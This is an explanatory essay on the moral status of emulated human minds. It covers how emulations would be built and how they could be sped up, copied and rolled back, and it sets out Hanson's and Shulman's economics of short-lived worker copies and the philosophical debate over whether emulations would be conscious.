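# The moral status of emulated minds run at high speed for training or work

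## What an emulated mind is and what can be done with one

A whole brain emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is a proposed computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Because it would be a program, its owner could run it faster than a human brain, stop it, copy it, or restart it from an old save. These powers would be very useful to an employer, but no employer has ever had them over a person, and ordinary moral rules give little guidance about them. Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation could be harmed at all and, if so, which of these acts would harm it.

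### How one would be made

After a 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that later authors still use. It divides emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model.

The most likely kind of scan destroys the brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes how technicians would freeze the brain, work through it layer by layer, and record where the neurons lie in each layer and how they connect. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that the images would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier step, recording the neurons firing while the brain is still alive. The recordings help make up for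 a limitation of electron microscope images, which show which cell connects to which but very little about the molecules that set the strength of a connection.

In the next step, translation, software traces each neuron through the stack of images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), sorts the cells by type and estimates the numbers that govern how each one behaves. An owner would save and copy the resulting file, which is roughly two hundred thousand times smaller than the images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of a human brain would take up at least two zettabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections at eight bytes per connection, which makes about 8,000 terabytes, or about 10,000 for a more detailed model that also tracks voltages and ion channels.

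A computer runs the model by applying update rules to the current state of every neuron and synapse, along with any signals arriving from outside, to calculate the state a millisecond or less later. It then repeats the process. This requires understanding how the parts behave, but not how the whole produces thought. The approach also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail, finer events stop making a difference to larger ones, much as the exact currents in a chip don't matter so long as the bits are right. They concede that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

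The model also needs a body, either virtual or robotic, so that it can send signals to muscles and receive sights, sounds and touch. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. They also warn that if the scan leaves out the spinal cord, the emulation might spend months of its own time essentially paralysed while it learned to control its new body.

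No one has emulated a human mind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and that people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, allow that it may never be feasible.

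Every moral claim about emulated workers therefore depends on someone building one that works. Bradley and Saad still give a decent reason to have the argument early. Useful emulations are not imminent, so people have no incentive yet to discount the emulations' interests.

### Emulation, imitation and trained AI

A program can act like a person without being an emulation of that person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the author's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far less information than its author's brain. A true emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

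The formal version is short. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by its state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f* that also takes in the input *I*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A second rule, *g*, turns the state into output: O(t) = g(x(t)). A simulation has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but it can use any rule to do so. An emulation has to use *f* itself, up to a relabelling of the states. Two programs could therefore be impossible to tell apart in conversation even if only one of them was an emulation. Even an emulation won't match the original perfectly, because brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that it stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

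Current AI models aren't emulations, because they aren't modeled on any particular brain. Their developers adjust the numbers inside a network until its outputs fit a large body of data. People building an emulation would also fit numbers to data, including the recordings, but the network's wiring would be copied from a particular person's brain. So an argument that emulations would be conscious because they work like brains doesn't carry over to chatbots.

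A model counts as an emulation relative to a chosen level of detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom rank several degrees of success. A model that produces generic brain activity, such as deep sleep, ranks low. One that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills ranks higher. They rank a model with conscious experiences, and one that is really the same person as the original, at the top, but decline to examine either because the criteria are philosophical. So a team could build an emulation that passes every engineering test and still not know whether it felt anything.

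### One worker, saved on Monday morning

Suppose a firm runs an emulation of an accountant, Ines, and an operator saves her at nine on Monday morning. ("She" is a convenience here and settles nothing.)

A checkpoint is a file that records every variable in the model at a given moment, here nine o'clock. It sits on a disk and does nothing. An instance is the running process, in which a computer works through the update rules step after step. Saving writes a checkpoint, and the instance carries on. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a layer of control software around any emulation to allocate computing power and keep the backups. Whoever controls that layer can do everything described below, and Ines may have no access to it.

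The operator first runs Ines at a speed-up factor of ten, meaning ten times the pace of a biological brain, so she experiences ten hours of subjective time for each hour of clock time. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives the simplest case, in which a mind with twice the serial processing power of a brain experiences two seconds for every one of ours. The checkpoint doesn't change. The instance goes through the same kind of steps as before, but faster, and the steps could be exactly the same if every input sped up to match. The inputs in an office won't speed up, so a client who takes six minutes to answer a message keeps Ines waiting for a subjective hour.

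Hardware limits how fast an emulated mind can run. Sotala points to Amdahl's law: if a fraction *p* of a program can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/n). For a program that is 99 per cent parallel, a thousand processors give a factor of about 91, and no number of processors can give more than 100. The distance between computers also limits speed. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the computers running a real-time emulation can't be further apart than that without adding delay. At 1,000 times real time, the limit is 300 metres. Emulations can also run slower than a biological brain. In a 2006 simulation of 22 million neurons, one second of brain activity took 5,942 seconds to compute, and Sandberg and Bostrom think early emulations would run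 slower than real time if computing power were the bottleneck.

At noon the operator pauses Ines. The computer stops before the next step and holds the current state in memory, and no subjective time passes. When it resumes, it computes the same step it would have computed without the pause. Ines would feel no gap, although she might notice that the clock had jumped. The pause creates no new file and leaves the Monday checkpoint unchanged.

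On Tuesday the firm wants five more accountants. Copying the Monday file only produces more files. To get workers, the operator has to start five instances, either one from each of five copies or all from the same file, with the same result. Each new instance begins with Ines's memories up to nine on Monday. The instances diverge at the first e-mail that differs, and random noise in the model could make them diverge even if the e-mails were identical. Each separate history is called a branch. Copies appeal to employers because a copy costs only the hardware to run it, as Sotala notes, whereas a human worker takes two decades or more to raise.

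On Thursday the original instance crashes, and the operator restores it by starting a new one from the Monday file. This is the same operation as Tuesday's copying, except that the original is no longer running. People would naturally describe it as bringing Ines back, whereas they would describe Tuesday's copying as making another Ines. In both cases the file is the same, and the new instance believes it is Monday morning.

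Suppose instead that nothing crashed, but by Friday morning Ines is worn out or has picked up some habit the firm dislikes. The operator ends Friday's instance and starts again from Monday's file. This is called a rollback, and it discards everything Ines learned or became in between. At ten times normal speed, four days of clock time amount to forty days for her. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that does this routinely to an emulation named Emma, because running her while she sleeps or declines costs money. If the operator saves Friday's state before ending the instance, someone could start it again later; otherwise it is lost. A person who met only the restarted Ines couldn't tell whether Friday's state had been saved.

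"Deleting Ines" is ambiguous for the same reason. The operator can end the instance but keep the files, so that she can be run again from any saved moment. The operator can also erase the files but leave the instance running, so that she continues without a backup. Restarting her becomes impossible only when the instance has ended and all copies of the files are gone.

### The moral terms

Anders Sandberg, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, gave much the same list of operations and said it "confuses many ethical systems". A few standard terms help show where the confusion lies.

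According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters to some degree for its own sake. The firm has a reason not to lose Ines's file because it would lose money, but that reason is for the firm's sake and gives Ines no moral status. Welfare is how well or badly things go for a being. It is affected by valenced experiences, which are conscious experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain or relief. It is disputed whether anything else affects welfare. This matters for emulations because a painless rollback involves no bad experience but still wipes out forty days of plans.

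Philosophers have proposed several grounds for moral status. One is consciousness, which Chalmers explains as there being something it is like to be the thing in question. A narrower one is the capacity to suffer or enjoy. Another is agency, which Kant understood as the capacity to set ends for oneself by reasoning and thought worthy of respect. Personhood requires more, typically self-awareness or an understanding of oneself as continuing through time. Many philosophers hold that persons have full moral status, which brings a very strong presumption against killing them or experimenting on them, even when this would bring greater benefits to others. Utilitarians instead add a being's pleasures and pains to the total along with everyone else's.

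These grounds nearly always occur together in a human adult, but they might not in an emulation. An observer could confirm that Ines plans, chooses and describes herself as a continuing subject, and still not know whether she feels anything.

On the accounts just given, Ines's moral status depends on what she is like, not on whether she is the same person as the human whose brain the technicians sliced. Someone deciding whether to upload does need to know whether the upload would be the same person, and Chalmers treats that question separately from consciousness. He grants that even an upload made while the original lives on would presumably have some rights.

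*Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of a paper by Sandberg on the ethics of emulation, lists a number of open problems, including what it means to "kill" one version of a mind and leave others running. For a worker like Ines, four questions matter most:

1. Is anyone there? If the running instance has no experiences, and moral status requires them, then nothing that happened that week could wrong her.
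2. How much does speed matter? An hour of tedious work at ten times normal speed might contain ten hours of tedium, or there might be some reason to count it as less.
3. How do copies count? Instances started from one file can have the same thoughts for a while, and it isn't obvious whether five of them suffering alike is five times as bad as one.
4. What is lost in a rollback? Friday's Ines has forty days behind her that Monday's never had, and ending her might be a death, or something closer to amnesia.

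## How fast, copyable minds would be trained and put to work

An employer who owned Ines's file would have ordinary commercial reasons for nearly everything that happened to her that week. Two writers have examined those reasons in detail. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which emulations do almost all the work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman looks more narrowly at what an employer gains from being able to save, copy and delete its workers. Neither had any emulations to study, so they started from what economists and psychologists know about human workers and asked what would change if the workers were files.

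### From one brain to many workers

Copies of one excellent accountant could fill every accounting job, so there would be little reason to scan an average one. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people, as unusual as today's billionaires and Olympic champions. He expects firms to scan people at the peak of their careers first, and later to turn to younger people, who learn better.

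Next, the firm trains one emulation, whereas an ordinary firm has to train every accountant it hires. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, compares emulations to software because a firm can train one and then make millions of copies. Ten years of training, spread over a million copies, comes to about five minutes per copy.

A firm can speed up an emulated mind by renting more processors. Hanson assumes that the cost is roughly proportional to the speed, up to at least a million times human speed. This holds only if enough of the emulation can run in parallel, because the parts that can't will limit how much extra processors help (Amdahl's law). If he is right, a subjective hour costs roughly the same at any speed in that range, and running a mind faster only gets the work done sooner. A firm with a thousand separate tax returns to check could just as well run a thousand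 copies at human speed as one copy at a thousand times human speed.

Ten copies couldn't each take one year of a ten-year training course, because each lesson builds on the last and Hanson assumes that nobody would know how to merge the copies afterwards. But one copy running at 1,000 times normal speed could finish the course in under four days, as long as nothing in it had to wait for the outside world.

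The firm can also save the emulation before training, start many instances from that checkpoint, teach each one differently and test them all. The best performers become the template for the next round, and the firm deletes the rest to free up the computers. Shulman imagines thousands or millions of copies going through different courses this way. He suggests the same method for testing changes to the emulation software that mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences. He expects most of those changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments would be feasible only if the firm could delete the failures.

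A firm could train many branches of an emulated mind and put copies of the best one to work. Suppose, for illustration, that the results of training follow a bell curve. The best of ten branches would then be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9, so a thousand branches would bring about two-thirds of the gain from a million. Training a thousand branches for 2,000 hours each would take two million hours of computing, which is only 0.2 per cent of the time used if copies of the winner go on to do a billion hours of work. The firm would need a good test, because the top scorer out of a million would probably have been lucky as well as able.

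Hanson says that firms would want trainees to vary a lot and workers to vary very little. That makes sense if a firm keeps only the best trainee but has to accept every worker's results.

The firm then saves the winner, starts an instance of it for each job and collects the results. Without merging instances, the firm can keep only their output, such as a finished tax return, a repaired pipe or a page of notes. Anything else an instance learned stays in that instance.

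Finally, the firm ends the instance or retires it. Retirement would mean running it slowly, since a mind run at a thousandth of its working speed costs a thousandth as much. Hanson calls this very cheap, and it would be for a worker at the end of a long career. But if each worker lasts only an hour, a thousand jobs would leave a thousand retirees, who together would cost as much to run as one working instance. The firm would have to slow them down much further or delete them.

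### The best hour, restarted 2,000 times

People work less well when they are tired, distracted or bored, and they do no work while asleep. Shulman points out that a firm that regularly saved its emulation's state could find the moment when the emulation was working best. For each short job, the firm would start a fresh copy from that saved state and delete the copy when the job was done, so no copy would run long enough to get tired.

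Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save themselves every five subjective minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8,000 terabytes for one mind, so full saves at that rate would fill 96,000 terabytes per subjective hour. A firm would presumably overwrite most of these saves once it had found a good one.

An example with invented numbers shows where the gain comes from. Ines checks an average of 10 tax returns an hour. One Tuesday, after a good night's sleep, she checks 16 between ten and eleven in the morning, and the firm happens to have saved a copy of her at ten. Hanson guesses that emulations would work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day. At that rate, if the firm runs Ines in the ordinary way, it also pays for computing during 2,000 hours of sleep and rest for every 2,000 hours of work.

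| | Ines, running continuously | Tuesday's Ines, restarted 2,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Returns checked per hour of work | 10 | 16 |
| Returns checked in total | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| Hours of computing | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Returns checked per hour of computing | 5 | 16 |

The restarted Ines does 3.2 times as much work for the same computing bill. If the continuous Ines kept human office hours, 2,000 hours of work would take about a year of running time, and the restarted Ines would do about seven times as much. Shulman says only that the method might multiply productivity "severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

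In the example, skipping rest contributes a factor of two, and working at peak rather than average performance contributes 1.6. The factor of two is fairly safe because everyone sleeps, but the 1.6 is a guess. Shulman says the gap between peak and average "could be very large" and cites research on rest breaks and on medical errors during long shifts, but he doesn't estimate its size.

Tiredness within the working day wouldn't explain a gap of 60 per cent. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), quotes Hanson's figures that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent for each minute of rest. An hour's work lowers performance by about 6 per cent, and a six-minute break restores it. The rest of Ines's improvement that morning could have come from sleep, mood or a lack of interruptions. It could also have come from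 an easy batch of returns, in which case restarting her wouldn't reproduce it.

The firm could run 2,000 instances side by side and finish the 2,000 hours in one hour, or run them in sequence at 1,000 times normal speed and finish in two. On Hanson's assumption about cost, either option would cost the same as running them one after another at normal speed.

Longer jobs need an extra step. If Ines has to read a client's accounts for three hours before she can be useful, restarting her from Tuesday's snapshot wastes those three hours every time. Shulman proposes taking a new snapshot once she has read the accounts and starting copies from it for each part of the job.

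Firms could use the same method to replace workers who have changed. Shulman suggests that a firm could exhaustively test a saved emulation's loyalties by staging situations and inspecting its software directly. The firm would then run copies that start with those loyalties, and end each copy before its experiences could alter them. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He expects such groups to outcompete emulations that would rather go on living, and warns that a government could staff its whole army and police with copies of a few saved emulations.

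Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks employers could get most of these gains through property rights, contracts and trade, without that much devotion. An emulation could agree, before being copied, to the terms on which each copy's life would end. He also thinks that relying on brief copies of one central emulation would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that stay in different jobs adapt to them, and those adaptations are hard to combine in a single mind, so the best all-rounder may be much worse at each job than the best specialist.

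Hanson expects that for some range of tasks, all the workers would be copies of one intensely trained emulation. So he and Shulman agree about how firms would produce workers, but disagree about how large the resulting groups would get and how closely their members would share values.

### Copies that last an hour

Hanson uses "spur" for a copy made at the start of the working day and ended or retired by the close of it. He expects spurs to do most of the work in the economy he describes, with many of their tasks taking about a subjective hour. He also expects most emulations to be temporary copies, deleted after a short task.

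In his talk *The Age of Em*, which shares its title with his book, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who is copied a thousand times each day when he is ready for work. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. After twenty years, that one remembers working two hours a day, but across all the copies, each day contains about 2,000 hours of work and 22 hours of everything else. Hanson predicts, without claiming they would be right, that workers would think of an ended copy as a part of their own day that they won't remember, because a competitive economy would select people who felt that way.

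For some jobs the forgetting is useful in itself. A spur could audit a company's confidential files, report only whether it had found anything illegal, and then end, erasing its memory of what it had read. Hanson proposes such spurs for counselling, auditing and police work.

The main drawback of spurs is that they don't learn. When a reader of the economics site Econlib (2016) asked why anyone would leave an emulation running after it had finished its task, Hanson answered that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. In the example above, the continuous Ines ends with 2,000 hours of experience, while Tuesday's Ines ends with none. If Tuesday's Ines misreads a rule, she may misread it 2,000 times. A sensible firm would probably keep one copy running and make the next day's batch from it, as the plumber's employer does.

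Short-lived copies, or spurs, may also do worse at jobs where the real problem isn't the one in the instructions. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says that a wandering mind helps a worker notice hidden problems and opportunities. He was answering Alexander's worry that employers would adjust emulations, as if with drugs, until they could think of nothing but the task, but his point seems to apply to spurs as well.

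### Hanson's economy

Hanson extends these working methods to a whole economy by making some simplifying assumptions. He assumes that emulations are cheap, and that people can run, stop, copy, erase, speed up or slow down an emulation but can't usefully redesign it beyond a few small tweaks. He also assumes that markets are competitive, with little regulation, and that nobody is in charge. He describes what would happen if people did the least to avoid it, and he neither recommends nor firmly predicts it. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that a scenario deserves a book if it has at least a one per cent chance of happening.

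The first result is very low wages. Suppose an emulated accountant earns twenty dollars an hour and runs on computers that rent for one dollar an hour. Anyone with the right to copy her can make nineteen dollars an hour by starting another copy. As more people do so, the extra accountants push down the wage and their demand for computers pushes up the rent, until another copy would make little profit. Shulman describes the same process. Hanson estimates that once emulations of a thousand people were competing for jobs, and a thousand useful tweaks were available, almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

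He adds that emulations on such wages needn't suffer hunger, sickness or dirt, because pleasant virtual surroundings cost very little. Free time costs more, since an idle hour uses as much computing as a working one.

The second result is very fast growth. Factories can already make machines quickly, but nobody can make workers quickly. In his 2012 talk, Hanson says that a person with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than a person with 500. If factories could make workers too, that limit would disappear. One of his two estimates of the new growth rate is based on how long today's factories take to make a set of machines like the ones they contain, which he puts at one to three months in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes.

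The other method is to extend the historical trend. In his talk, Hanson says the human economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers, and every fifteen years since industrialization. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 67-fold with industry. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to roughly three weeks to three months. In the book, a similar calculation gives a week to a month, and Hanson settles on a month.

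Hanson considers it a myth that fast minds would greatly speed up economic growth. He thinks growth depends mostly on how quickly factories can make more labour.

Hanson's figure for typical speed, about 1,000 times human, comes from a trade-off. At that speed, signal delay prevents an emulation from holding a normal conversation with anyone more than about 15 kilometres away, and the distance shrinks as speed rises. But if an emulation runs too slowly, the economy changes around it and its training goes out of date before its career is over. If the economy doubles every month, an emulation at 1,000 times human speed lives through about 83 years per doubling, and Hanson thinks a career might last about a century. The typical speed therefore depends on the economy's growth rate. If the economy doubled every year, an emulation at about 83 times human speed would have the same amount of time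 per doubling.

### What each result depends on

Cheap copying is enough to make some of these practices worthwhile. Even without competitors, a firm or government department would save money by training one emulation and copying it, restarting it from its best hour, and using short-lived copies. But either could choose not to, and let its emulations keep their evenings free.

If restarting emulations triples what a worker produces for the same computing, a firm that refuses pays three times as much for the computing behind each tax return. Shulman expects even a modest advantage to let one line of emulations outbid the others for computers, until emulations that won't accept deletion can't afford to run.

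Wages near the cost of hardware also require that nobody limits the number of copies. Hanson agrees that under strong population control the few emulations could all be rich, but he doubts anyone could enforce it, because that would take a worldwide authority to check what everybody's computers were running. Shulman argues that a country that restricted copying on its own could quickly fall behind one that didn't, both economically and militarily, though he assumes an economy that doubles in weeks. He adds that a private group that controlled an improved emulation would earn more by limiting copies than by selling as many as it could, much as a software company does.

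Ownership makes only a limited difference to the model. Hanson says that if free workers earn barely enough to pay for their own computing, an owner gains little by enslaving them, since a slave costs about as much to run.

### Doubts about the model

Economists have found the predicted growth hardest to believe. A doubling every month would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. In the Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that zoning, regulation, natural resources and location would get in the way, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the current growth rate. Hanson replied, in an exchange that Caplan published in a second Econlib post (2016), that someone could have raised the same objection before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame the obstacles that delayed both. Caplan answered that monthly doubling would mean overcoming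 an accelerating series of obstacles.

Caplan's argument seems stronger. Two earlier jumps are very few to draw a trend from, and Hanson calls the trend a weak clue. But the case for restarting Ines's best hour doesn't depend on that trend, because doing so would save just as much money per tax return in an economy that doubled every fifteen years.

Bill Woolsey raised another doubt in a comment on Econlib, asking what the emulations would produce and why anyone would want it. Hanson replied that an economy at subsistence level mostly produces what its members need to survive, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. In a follow-up comment under the second post, Woolsey said that human populations grow because people want sex and children, but that it isn't clear why anyone would want as many emulations as possible.

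Part of the answer is that the number of copies can grow without anyone wanting that outcome, since someone has a reason to start another copy as long as it earns more than it costs. But a copy earns money only if someone buys its work, and Hanson's reply does a better job of explaining what the economy would produce than why demand would keep growing.

Employers might never need emulations if other kinds of AI can do the work first. Hanson's model assumes that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. He based this on asking experienced researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, which suggested another two to four centuries. Alexander objects in Slate Star Codex that Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who expected human-level AI within about fifty years,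 and that engineers usually build a machine for a job well before they can copy the biology. Hanson made his estimate in 2016 or earlier, and AI has since advanced much faster than it implied.

On The Jim Rutt Show, the host argued that making emulations would have little point if other AI came first. Hanson replied that emulations don't have to be better at everything. If they were the best workers for a substantial share of jobs, his account would still apply to those jobs. He also said that some people would want emulation as a way to live forever, so there might be a market for it even without employers. But if other software did every job better and more cheaply, no firm would have a commercial reason to restart Ines.

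## Whether a running emulation would have experiences

A firm that restarts the emulation of Ines 2,000 times from her best hour may be putting somebody through 2,000 hours of checking tax returns, or it may be running an accounting program that experiences nothing. Watching the emulation work won't settle which, because a faithful emulation would complain of boredom whenever the original Ines would have, whether or not it felt bored.

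The usual reason for thinking that Ines would feel the boredom is substrate independence, the thesis that a system with the right organisation has a mind, whatever it is made of. Computational functionalism makes the stronger claim that running the right computation is enough. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) points out that someone could think certain silicon devices would be conscious and still deny that running a program could make them so. Ines is a program on an ordinary computer, so the argument that she would feel the boredom depends on the stronger claim.

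### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers admits that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious, but adds that nobody knows how a lump of neurons could be either. To get further, he imagines a tiny robot that attaches itself to one neuron in a living brain, learns how that neuron responds to its neighbours, and takes over its job. The robot then moves on to the next neuron. If the patient is the original Ines, the argument runs like this:

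1. An artificial part can match what a neuron does to its neighbours in every situation.
2. If every part matches, Ines behaves just as she would have without the surgery, and keeps saying that she is conscious.
3. As the replacements go on, her experience must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain.
4. It doesn't vanish suddenly.
5. It doesn't fade.
6. So it remains, even when no neurons are left.

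The argument against sudden vanishing is that it would make a whole conscious life depend on one neuron, or on a fragment of one. Suppose Ines's experience stopped when the robot replaced one part. Surgeons could have replaced that part in ten smaller pieces instead, and her experience would then either fade across the ten or stop with one of them. If it stopped with one, they could divide that piece too, and keep dividing until they reached a single neuron or a fragment of it.

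Fading is harder to rule out. Halfway through, Ines might see only in black and white, or see but no longer hear. Yet she would still describe a sunset in the usual words and believe nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person whose faculties all work normally could be so wrong about her own experience.

Even if an emulation has experiences, they might differ from those of a biological brain. Chalmers has a companion argument, "dancing qualia", in which someone switches control of a person back and forth between her brain and its functional duplicate. If the duplicate saw blue where the brain saw red, her experience would change with each switch and she would never notice. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that consciousness is an organisational invariant, meaning that systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same experiences.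 He therefore thinks a simulated mind would be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer, although many other properties don't carry over to simulations, such as the wetness of a rainstorm. If he is right, Ines would feel the same tedium as a human accountant.

He also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, hardly anyone will doubt that the replacements preserve consciousness. This prediction is probably true, but people's lack of doubt wouldn't be evidence that consciousness is preserved, because the friends and relatives would act the same way if it weren't.

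### Where critics leave the argument

Some critics deny that matching parts could exist. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose argument Seth summarises, says that replacing living parts with silicon would inevitably change how the brain works, because neural activity also depends on metabolism, electromagnetic fields and very fine timing. If Ines starts behaving differently, we need not conclude that her experience stays the same. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that diffuses through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging molecules, which makes their signalling and upkeep hard to separate.

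This objection counts more against gradually replacing a brain's neurons than against the finished emulation. A silicon neuron inside a living brain has to detect real nitric oxide, whereas an emulation would only have to update another set of numbers, though this might take a lot of computation. Chalmers allows for this by including anything that turns out to matter, even if it is smaller than a neuron or outside the neurons. But his argument about the finished emulation depends on half-replaced brains, and if nobody could build those, it would not support a conclusion about the emulation.

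The new parts don't have to match the originals perfectly, since brains are noisy anyway. A patient whose new parts stayed within the normal range of that noise would still function normally, and it would be just as strange for her experience to fade. This reasoning doesn't apply to coarser models, which drop some of the brain's abilities.

Ned Block accepts the surgery for the sake of argument but rejects the claim that experience couldn't fade. He thinks the argument assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on the material, replacing the material changes the experience, and the patient needn't notice the change.

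John Searle thought that a patient might notice her experience fading as chips replaced her brain. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagines her going blind and hearing her own voice say, outside her control, that she sees a red object. But every part of her brain does what it would have done if she were calmly looking at something red, so no part is free to produce horror or the thought that something has gone wrong. This makes Block's patient, who notices nothing, easier to believe in.

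Derek Shiller worries that, if "part" is defined loosely enough, someone could divide a bucket of water into parts that briefly mirror the organisation of a brain. He therefore requires, among other things, that a part play its role through its own causal powers. Silicon neurons in Ines's skull would have a good chance of meeting that requirement. It is less clear that an emulated neuron would, because it is a few numbers in memory that do nothing until a processor reads them.

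### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is the most developed theory of consciousness that counts against emulated workers being conscious. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it affects itself as a whole in ways that its parts could not. Φ (phi) is the theory's measure of this.

If two switches each copy the other's last position, their current positions determine their next ones. Cutting the wires between them removes that predictability, so the connected pair does something its halves can't do separately. If each switch copies only itself, the same cut changes nothing. If one switch copies the other but never influences it, the pair also has no integration under integrated information theory, because the influence runs only one way. To find Φ for a larger system, one looks for the cut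 that does the least damage and measures how much the system loses from it.

Brains are full of loops, so they should score high on integrated information theory's measure of consciousness. A conventional processor running a brain emulation fetches some numbers, updates them and writes them back. The numbers for two neighbouring neurons don't act on each other, and the circuits have the same wiring whether the program is an emulation or a spreadsheet. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the physical computer would probably break down into many parts with little causal structure of their own, whatever software it ran.

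Tononi and Christof Koch (2015) argue in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* that a program simulating a brain down to the biophysics of its synapses would not be conscious, for the same reason that a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself. Chalmers agrees that simulated rain doesn't make anything wet. They disagree over whether consciousness is more like gravity, which a simulation doesn't reproduce, or more like being a computer, which it does, and neither comparison shows which is right.

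*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Graham Findlay, William Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory to pairs of systems small enough to analyse. The systems were made of simple on/off units, and one member of each pair was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other with full functional equivalence. By the theory's measures, the two still differed in experience, whatever the simulated system did. The paper cautiously extends this result to people, saying that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, and possibly even simulate our neurons, without having our experience. The result shows what the theory implies, so it can only be as convincing as the theory.

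*The Problem with Phi*, a critique of integrated information theory, reports Tononi and Koch's claim that an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, while an emulation on a conventional computer would not. On this view, Ines might have experiences on one machine and none on another, even if she prepared identical tax returns on both. An operator who moved her between the machines could start or stop her experiences without either Ines or the operator knowing.

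It also means that defenders of the theory can accept half of Chalmers's argument. He allows two versions of the surgery. One replaces the neurons with silicon circuits, and the other moves their processing to a computer linked to the brain by radio. Circuits wired like the neurons could preserve Φ. With the radio link, Φ would collapse at some point while Ines carried on talking, and the theory implies that her experience would end then. Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) turns the replacement argument against the theory for this reason.

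A related objection is that no experiment could refute the theory. Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2019) observe in *The Unfolding Argument* that a network with loops can be unrolled into a longer network that has no loops and gives the same responses. The theory implies that only the first could be conscious, yet both would give the same answers to any question about what they felt.

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different problem by showing that simple arrangements of logic gates, which do nothing anyone would call thinking, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi replied that a large enough grid of such gates would be conscious. His reply is consistent with his theory, but it makes a high Φ look like a poor guide to who can suffer.

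In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman endorse substrate independence, the view that a system can have conscious experiences if it implements the right computational structures and processes, whatever hardware it runs on. This contradicts theories on which an emulation could run the right computations and still feel nothing because of its hardware. Those theories face a problem that substrate independence avoids. Suppose a human named Ines and her emulation both say "this is tedious", and matching steps produce the words in each case. If the emulation feels nothing, those steps can produce the sentence without any feeling, so it is hard to see why Ines's saying it should count as evidence that she feels something. A defender of such a theory can answer that each of us knows our own experience directly, without relying on what we say. That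 explains how Ines knows she has feelings, but it doesn't help anyone else decide whether she does.

### Life, and states that no one can copy

Biological naturalists think that consciousness depends on something about living brains that a program leaves out. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker, and imagined a man running it by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes do. He concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce a mind.

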